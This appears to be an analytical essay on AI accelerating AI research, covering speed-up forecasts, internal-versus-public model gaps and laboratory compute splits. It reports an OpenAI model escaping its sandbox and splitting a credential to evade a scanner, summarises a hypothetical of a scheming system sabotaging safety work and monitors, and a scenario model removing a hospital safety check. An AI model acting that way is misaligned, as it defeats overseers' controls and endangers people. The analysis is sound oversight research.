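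These guesses multiply to 5.8, which is lowered to 5 in the final estimate. Under the Amdahl formula, a hundredfold speed-up in coding would give an overall speed-up of 5 only if coding had been about 81% of the work. If coding was a smaller share, much of the predicted gain has to come from using chips better rather than from time saved on coding.

For the superhuman researcher, they imagine the whole staff working 30 times as fast. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. Extrapolating from informal polls, they estimate that this cuts progress per hour of thought to about 22% of its former level, for an overall speed-up of 7. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed-up by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5. Lack of diversity roughly halves it, giving 26. A separate survey of five current or former laboratory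 employees yields 24 after adjustments.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures include the same multiplier of 2.5 for better researchers. That multiplier came from eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 5 for the superhuman coder came from a list of gains. Extending that list to the superhuman researcher gives 417, which the authors reject as too high. They accept that this also counts against the 5.

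To turn speed-ups into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long each advance would take people without AI help or more compute. Their medians are about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, another 19 to a superintelligent researcher and another 95 to superintelligence. With AI speeding up research by a growing multiple, the median for all three steps together falls to about a year. But their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they say much of the forecast is intuition.

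The AI Futures Project now expects smaller speed-ups to AI research before coding is fully automated. Largely for this reason, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. A later update also accounted for the training a company must do before it can benefit from a software improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

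### When progress accelerates by itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software doubles the research they can do on the same chips. Efficiency here means how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, usually written *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

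In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* is 1.2, they take 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months. But if *r* is 0.8, they take 14, 17 and 20 months, so progress slows and there is no explosion.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. By this arithmetic, they would do so only if *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research, because good ideas get harder to find.

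Forecasters disagree a good deal about *r* for AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies about 4. They report that Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model influenced theirs, first guessed 2 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think *r* is near or below 1 once the model includes the need for data and for chips to run experiments. They expect any acceleration to end before efficiency improves tenfold.

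Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson partly about what to measure. He mainly asks how much less compute a new method needs to match an old model. They also want to know how much more compute an old method would need to match a new model, and sometimes no amount would be enough. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without catching the best chess programs. They have a point, but the compute an old method would need is hard to measure, so their higher figure is also harder to check.

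Acceleration could also begin before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general condition, which multiplies three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves as research effort grows (the return *r*)
- how much effective research effort grows as AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes as software efficiency improves

Each quantity compares percentage changes, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of these quantities is above 1. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and criticised the company for overlooking much the same possibility, that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

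*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for both the rising difficulty of research and the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research. Because of this delay, a laboratory whose loop had crossed the threshold might show little sign of it for a while.

### What laboratories and outsiders measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on how much of its research AI does. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* gives the headline result: Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. (Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

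The scale, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where AI "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration between AI and people) or above, but none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Because Claude models rated the work of Claude models, outsiders would reasonably want people to re-rate a sample.

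The index measures a share of work, not the speed of research. If 26% of tasks took 26% of the time, and Claude did them instantly while nothing else changed, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, since people still have to supervise. But the index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and if that rise continued, the laboratory would soon reach the part of Amdahl's table where speed-ups grow quickly.

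Staff surveys give higher estimates. Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain in the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who report both figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR said the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

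Tests of research ability show uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. IFP, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. The comparison is small, with only two researchers and one problem, but the task required choosing experiments as well as coding them.

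OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much more the company relies on these models, but not how much faster its research goes. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that in early September OpenAI published its own update on automating research.

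If AI were already making AI progress much faster, AI capabilities should be rising faster. IFP finds limited evidence of this. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a new, steeper trend, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. Epoch's result deserves more weight because Epoch has no product to promote. However, a general test could miss a narrow improvement in research skills, and Epoch can test only the models it has access to.

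Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they put the return to research at about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the loop would sustain itself if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubled research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

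They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made staff four times as productive, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%, compounded. The true figure could well be lower, because the fourfold estimate is probably too high and human labour is only part of what research needs.

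But 9% is an average, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate the authors cite, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But if OpenAI's 100-fold increase means that research inputs are growing faster than the authors assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is a reasonable best guess, but the data don't rule out that it already is.

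### Whether chips hold it back

The most serious objection to a fast loop is that researchers, human or AI, need chips to test their ideas. If a company gets a million AI researchers overnight but no extra compute for experiments, most of them will be waiting for chips. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but research progresses only about 50 times faster because OpenBrain is short of compute for experiments.

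Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. The eight friends they surveyed thought research would go about six times as fast in a company where everyone was as good as the best employee as in one where everyone was average. Companies also pay their top researchers enormous sums, which would make little sense if only chips mattered. The salaries are better evidence than the survey because the companies are spending real money, but they show only that *a few* excellent people are valuable, not how much the ten-thousandth copy of one of them would add.

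Economists ask how far research labour can replace compute for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the attempt was inconclusive.

Separately, some software improvements may help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms raised the efficiency of the first stage of training about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than the laboratory has for training. A laboratory with highly capable AI researchers but no new chips would then progress quickly for a while and plateau.

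Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that models have kept improving with a fixed amount of compute. They concede that part of this improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one that itself needed a large training run. Their reply about experiments is decent, but their reply about training is weaker. The need for chips will probably make the loop much slower than the number of AI researchers suggests, but nobody yet knows whether it would slow the loop enough to keep *r* below 1.

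### A lead that changes without a government acting

Scenarios about states usually measure one country's lead in time, as The New '90s does. When research runs faster, a lead of the same length covers more progress, as does a detection lag. A government can also gain or lose a lead without doing anything.

In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind the United States in August 2027. AI makes Chinese research 10 times as fast and American research 25 times as fast. If the Americans had kept up that pace for the previous two months, they would have made 50 months' worth of progress at human speed, which would take the Chinese five months at their own pace. The lead would have grown from two months to five without either government tightening export controls, opening a datacentre or stealing anything. The Chinese AI would probably improve during those five months, but so would the American AI.

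A leading laboratory could also lose its lead without outsiders noticing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce "growth spurts". For example, software that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Once AI has made such gains, progress slows to the pace of the parts it can't yet improve. The leader would reach this point first, and a rival still making the easy gains would catch up.

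A government watching its economy might miss either change. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than in AI's usefulness across the economy. National output could look normal while one company pulled far ahead of the rest. The designers of an exercise that opens with America a year ahead would need to decide how fast each side's research is progressing.

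## Using a model inside the company before releasing it

A model can speed up a laboratory's research long before anyone outside can try it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. During those months, people who judged the state of AI by the products they could use were relying on an older model.

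Stix and her co-authors define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Internal deployment differs from training, which changes the model. It also differs from testing, which measures what the model can do, because employees are using the model for work they need done, such as fixing a bug. A limited release gives selected customers or partners access, so the model is no longer exclusive to the developer, though the public still can't use it.

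These activities overlap in practice. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model resolved more than 100 open mathematical problems in less than a month of training. Testing a model on an unsolved problem is also a way of using it, because a correct solution is useful in itself. The cases below therefore date internal use from the day staff could use a model for ordinary work or, if the company hasn't given that day, from the earliest date by which the model had produced something of value.

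The internal version of a model may also differ from the public one. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests, but they also experiment with "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. An internal model might have permission to change the company's code, or even the training of its own successor. In 2025 Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what access companies gave their internal models. Anthropic has since provided some. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company as saying that it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less human interaction than it had allowed earlier models.

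### Two paths to harm

The first danger Stix and colleagues describe is that a company will use a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, to do AI research. In their example, a company tells a system to improve AI research, and it soon cuts the cost of training to a third. The developers respond by giving it more autonomy and more compute. When ethics reviews and arguments among staff start to slow it down, it learns that quietly working around them gets results. By the end it may be hiding copies of itself, sabotaging safety research or tampering with the systems that monitor it. Stix and colleagues call this covert pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming", and it is especially dangerous here because the system helps to build its successors.

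The example is hypothetical, but OpenAI has reported behavior like its early steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post an experiment's results only to Slack, a messaging system, but the experiment's public instructions said to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model therefore spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them later.

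This wasn't scheming, since the model openly told the user that it was getting around the scanner. The example needs both persistence that turns into rule-breaking and a hidden goal, and this incident shows only the first. Internal deployment let OpenAI catch behaviour that its existing tests had missed, because only a limited group had the model and OpenAI was monitoring them. The company then paused access, wrote new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. If OpenAI had shortened the gap by releasing the model straight away, outsiders would have discovered the problem instead.

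The second danger, which doesn't require misaligned AI, is that a company or a few people in it might use rapidly improving AI to gather economic or political power, in the worst case enough to seize control of a government. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders could miss this because the improvement might come almost entirely from software, without huge new datacentres. But forecasters dispute whether software can improve quickly without many more chips. If researchers need far more chips to keep improving the software, the build-up of chips will be hard to hide.

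### How far ahead is the internal model?

The internal-public gap is the time between a model's first serious use inside the company and its public release. To express it as capability, suppose a company releases every model *g* months after its staff start using it, and the ability of its best models doubles every *T* months. Today's best public model is then as good as the best internal model was *g* months ago. Ability has doubled *g*/*T* times since, so the internal model is

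2^(*g*/*T*)

times ahead.

| Gap (*g*) | Doubling time (*T*) | Doublings hidden | Internal model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 7 months | 0.86 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 2 months | 3 | 8 times |

"Ability" here means METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks, and speeding up a piece of financial software took about eight hours. A lead of 2.8 times therefore means that if the best public model can handle ten-hour tasks, the internal one can handle 28-hour tasks, not that it is 2.8 times as useful.

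The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's record since 2019, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four months for the more recent trend. The last row of the table shows the effect of AI doubling the recent pace of research. Stix and colleagues consider a similar doubling, in which AI software efficiency improves ninefold a year instead of threefold, so a year's progress takes six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but three times the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement a year.) If a company never changed its release schedule, its lead over the public would grow from 2.8 to 8 times.

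METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task in the collection, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. This is a problem for anyone interested in internal models, because METR's measurements are least reliable for the strongest models.

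The trend is also biased. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, written when OpenAI's latest model had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, notes that METR's series covered only public models, not the best ones companies had internally. This doesn't affect *T* if the gap between public and internal models stays constant, because internal progress then follows the same curve a few months earlier. But if companies are holding models back for longer than they used to, internal ability is doubling faster than the public trend, and the formula underestimates the lead.

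The formula also assumes smooth progress, but Mythos Preview was a jump. Anthropic's staff had it for six weeks before the limited release, which the formula converts to a lead of only 1.3 times at *T* = 4. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates the jump from a chart of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, when the previous pace was about 16 points a year. The post's title comes from multiplying two months by the steeper slope of the new trend, but 8 points is about six months of progress at the old pace. Even by that lower estimate, Anthropic's staff had about six months of progress that nobody outside had access to for six weeks.

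### Cases with dates

Companies rarely publish all three relevant dates: when staff first used a model, when the company disclosed it, and when the public got access. In the table, "at least" marks a gap that may be much longer than the figure shown, because the date of first use is missing or the model was still unreleased.

| Model | First internal use | Company's disclosure | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
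| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | March 2023, public | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 6 weeks to partners; unknown to public |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Unknown, by May 2026 | May 2026; internal problems disclosed 20 July | None by 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, by 1 August 2026 | By 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 1 month |
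| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown, by 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | At least 82 days |

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving a model to staff at large. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, for cyber defence only.

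The dates of internal use are much vaguer for OpenAI's long-horizon model. OpenAI announced in May that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that the disproof came up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. Outsiders learned only on 20 July that staff had been using the model, that OpenAI had paused their access, and that it had restored limited access "several weeks ago". OpenAI didn't say when staff started using the model or when it paused their access.

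Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, reported on 1 August that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to work on ten open problems. OpenAI released Astra in early September. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids and credited it to an internal system. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the model behind it "significantly more capable" than Astra. The public had only just received Astra, OpenAI's best product, and the company was already using a better model, so the release didn't close the gap between what OpenAI had and what the public could use.

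OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, announced a large collection of further results from the same model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI was working on a release but gave no date. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, dated 29 November 2026, still describes the model as not public.

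The manuscripts are better evidence of when the model existed than of how capable it is. Infobae reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them after experts found a significant error, and that only about 42% of the main results have a proof that a computer can check. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, a set of equations used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* attributes the proof to "one of its unreleased models". It is not known whether this is the same model.

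Anthropic has also revealed how much it uses AI internally. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is a tenth of the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, though those copies think far faster. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people look at about 50 of them. The figures show large-scale internal use, but they can't be used to measure the gap between internal use and public release, because the report doesn't specify which models the agents ran on or whether the public had them too.

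Every date in the table is public because a company chose to publish it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely through patchy, voluntary disclosures, although some early laws now require more. The table may therefore over-represent gaps that companies were willing to discuss, and it would omit a model that staff used for a year if nobody mentioned it publicly.

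### Reasons to wait and reasons to release

A company may delay releasing a model to keep its methods secret. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the market, selling access to the models that lead there would help competitors catch up. They think a company might eventually earn more by using a model to multiply its own research workforce than by selling it. The long-horizon model's escape to GitHub is a small example of a company losing a method to competitors. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but others had already copied the method, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used it in a later entry and credited OpenAI's model.

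Companies also hold models back for safety. Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview largely because the model could, by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In the newsletter article *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially kept from the public altogether. But keeping a dangerous model inside the company doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as the models improve.

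The supply of chips is also a constraint, because serving a model to customers takes compute that the company could use for research instead. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised an estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company facing that shortage may not have enough chips to serve its best model to everyone, even if it wants to.

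Companies also have reasons to release a model. Sales help pay for the chips, and customers may leave for a rival with a better product. A released model also attracts researchers who want to work at the company that built it. But a company can get some of these benefits without releasing anything. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the mathematics papers could help OpenAI's planned stock market launch by making its models look close to AGI. The same papers could also attract young mathematicians looking for jobs. Publishing a model's results may be enough for investors and recruits, but paying customers need access to the model itself.

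### Does competition keep the gap short?

A sceptic might say that none of this matters because competition prevents any company from holding back its best model for long. The dates give this some support. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI when the company had few serious rivals, while Mythos Preview reached its first outside users in six weeks. Epoch AI found that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a company that held a model back for a year would probably have little left to sell.

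However, Epoch's four months start when a company releases a closed model. The time the model spends inside the company before release comes on top of that, so competition from open models would put pressure on the company only after both periods. Companies also respond to what they know of their rivals, so if several are holding back similar models, none feels much pressure to release first. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, is not competing to release products in the meantime, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep the models it builds along the way internal.

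Competition also affects how a company uses the model before release. The more it fears its rivals, the more reason it has to put its best model to work on research immediately, before the safety checks that a public release would require. Competition may well keep gaps down to months, and the few known dates suggest that it mostly has. But that is reassuring only while AI research advances little in a few months. With *T* at four months, a three-month gap is a lead of 1.7 times, but if *T* fell to one month, the same gap would be a lead of eight times.

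### Dating AGI by its announcement

A scenario that opens with a company or government announcing AGI assumes that the announcement comes soon after the system starts work, or that nothing important happens in between. If staff at the company in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had been using their system for six months before the announcement, the company might by then have a successor 2.8 times ahead, and the President's advisers would be making policy for the older system.

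Moving the date back to first internal use wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the company may not know on the first day what the model can do. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, another forum post, Anthropic's staff claimed several times in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had produced major research contributions by itself, but these claims didn't hold up on closer inspection. An official who had heard them in early March would have been alarmed too soon. A scenario could instead give separate dates for when staff start using the system, when they understand what it can do, when the government learns of it, and when the public gets access. An announcement date directly fixes only one of these, so the scenario's writers have to choose the others, whether or not they tell the players.

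## How a laboratory divides its computing power

Each AI worker inside the company uses compute that could have gone to customers, training or experiments. Somebody has to decide which of these gets less, and that decision can speed up or slow down the company's research.

### What the chips are for

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, sorts a leading company's compute by use. With some merging, his categories are:

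- Training runs, which produce the next model. Dean separately counts synthetic data, the training material that existing models generate for new ones.
- Experiments, the smaller runs that test ideas before the company risks a large one.
- Serving customers, which means running released models for people outside.
- Internal AI workers, the copies of a model that do research inside the company.
- Safety research, which cuts across the rest because the people who study whether a model is safe also need experiments and AI workers. Dean gives monitoring, in which a cheaper model checks what other models produce, a small share of its own.

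Companies say little about who decides how to divide their computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran its products, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided research's share. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

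Some laboratories depend on a parent company to decide how much compute they get. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) typically get their compute this way. Dean guesses that Google and Meta used about 30% of their AI chips to develop AGI in 2024, and most of the rest to run recommendation systems. He forecasts that these shares will rise to 90% for Google and 80% for Meta by the end of 2027. An increase from 30% to 90% would triple the compute of Google's laboratory even if Google bought no more chips.

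### What a national total leaves out

Defence scenario sets treat compute as a national resource that governments can limit through export controls or expand through datacentre construction. These policies matter a good deal because they affect how many chips a country has to allocate. But the national total is a poor guide to what any one laboratory is doing. Epoch AI finds that frontier laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so many chips could move from one user to another within a country.

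In Dean's forecast, China's share of the world's AI compute stays at around 13% from 2024 to 2027, but Beijing moves most of that compute into AGI development, which grows from 2 or 3% of the world total to 12%. An analyst who tracked only China's share of the world's chips would miss this shift.

The same thing can happen inside one company. For example, a hypothetical company starts with half its compute serving customers and moves 20 percentage points of that share to internal AI workers.

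| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 30% |
| Experiments | 30% | 30% |
| Training runs | 15% | 15% |
| Internal AI workers | 5% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

If the company had 20,000 copies of its model doing research before, it now has 100,000, provided they run at the same speed. The increase is fivefold because the starting share was small. Moving *x* percentage points of computing power to a use that already has *w* points multiplies that use's share by (*w* + *x*)/*w*, so the same 20 points would have raised the share for experiments by only two-thirds.

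This swap is also about the easiest, because customers and internal workers both need chips to run a finished model, often the same one. Spare chips are harder to use for a large training run, which needs many of them closely connected, and Dean doubts that OpenAI's suppliers could have linked enough for a larger run in 2024.

Research wouldn't go five times as fast, since each worker would have a fifth as much compute for experiments. The company might do better to give 10 percentage points to workers and 10 to experiments, which would triple the workforce and leave each worker with more than twice as much experiment compute as in the first version. Dean expects an even more lopsided split, with internal workers at about 6% of compute throughout 2027 and experiments at 35% by the end of the year. A planner should therefore watch both uses of compute.

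### What customers could notice

In the example, customers lose 40% of the compute that served them. The company might ration use, raise prices, let its products slow down or move people to a smaller model. It might also delay releasing its best model, as Dean expects companies to do in 2027. People outside the company could see any of these changes.

However, none of it would prove that the company had moved chips to research, because the same things, including usage limits, happen when demand grows faster than supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors its customers consistently want more compute than it has.

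Better software could also hide the transfer. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through both lower prices and greater efficiency. If all of that reduction had come from efficiency, the company in the example could make the whole transfer and still complete as many customer tasks as before.

A change in the split is even harder to notice when the fleet is growing. If the company doubles its fleet while changing the split, its customers get 20% more compute even though their share falls from 50% to 30%. The internal workforce, meanwhile, grows tenfold. Real fleets have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

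### The splits that companies have revealed

Real figures are scarce, and most measure spending rather than numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 split from documents that investors received that September. It estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). The estimate relies on projections for the last quarter and a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. It leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

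Anthropic's figures are newer and come from the prospectus for its stock market launch, though Tom's Hardware had to estimate parts of the breakdown.

| Company and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% |

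Free access to Claude accounts for the rest of Anthropic's compute, up to 5% in the first period and 7% in the second.

OpenAI shifted computing power towards its users, while Anthropic cut the share for paying customers by about 17 percentage points in a year, nearly as much as in the invented example. Anthropic's customers would have had trouble noticing, because the company spent 2.3 times as much on serving them as a year earlier, though it spent about five times as much on everything else. Outsiders can see this shift only because Anthropic had to publish accounts to sell shares.

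The last column combines uses that a planner would want to separate. Epoch AI finds that the final training runs behind released models take only a small fraction of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Neither OpenAI's figures nor Anthropic's show how much of the rest goes to internal AI workers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* offers a hint, reporting in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. A use that starts at 1% of a company's compute and doubles monthly reaches 32% in five months. Such growth can't last long, but an annual figure could miss most of it.

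### The splits in the forecasts

Dean gives a figure for every use of computing power, which no real company does. He calls this part of his forecast a best guess and says it is less well informed than his estimates of chip production.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Internal AI workers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
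| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Customers' share of the compute falls by more than half, but they end up with over 20 times as much as in 2024 because the company's fleet grows from the equivalent of 250,000 H100s to 15 million.

So far the forecast has a mixed record. Dean predicted that serving customers would take 30% of compute in 2025, but OpenAI, the company he had in mind, was using about half its compute for this. Anthropic's move towards research fits his forecast better. His figure for experiments in 2024 also looks too low, since Epoch AI thinks most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The forecast's sharp turn towards experiments comes in 2027 and depends on the rapid automation of research that *AI 2027* describes.

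Safety gets very little compute. Dean's table gives alignment 3% of the company's internal work in late 2027, which would be about 2% of all its compute. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the same company, OpenBrain, as giving alignment 3% of its compute, so the forecasters are slightly inconsistent about what the 3% is a share of.

That later scenario gives OpenBrain two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The safety team then finds that the model's bad behaviour has become harder to catch but hasn't really declined. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. It uses some of the extra compute for deception probes, which look for suspicious patterns in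 the model's internal activity. Its next model seems better behaved, though the company can't rule out that the remaining faults have become subtler.

A national count of chips would not show the move from 4% to 9%. The scenario does not establish that this move would make a real model safer, because its author, who says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, chose for the research to go fairly well. It does show why a planner might care about a few percentage points, since three companies with similar models and chip fleets can be taking quite different risks.

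### The 20% promise

In the scenario, the share of compute devoted to safety reaches 20% after the White House forces the companies to combine their chips. In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team set up to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote as he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never gave the team the compute it had promised and that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

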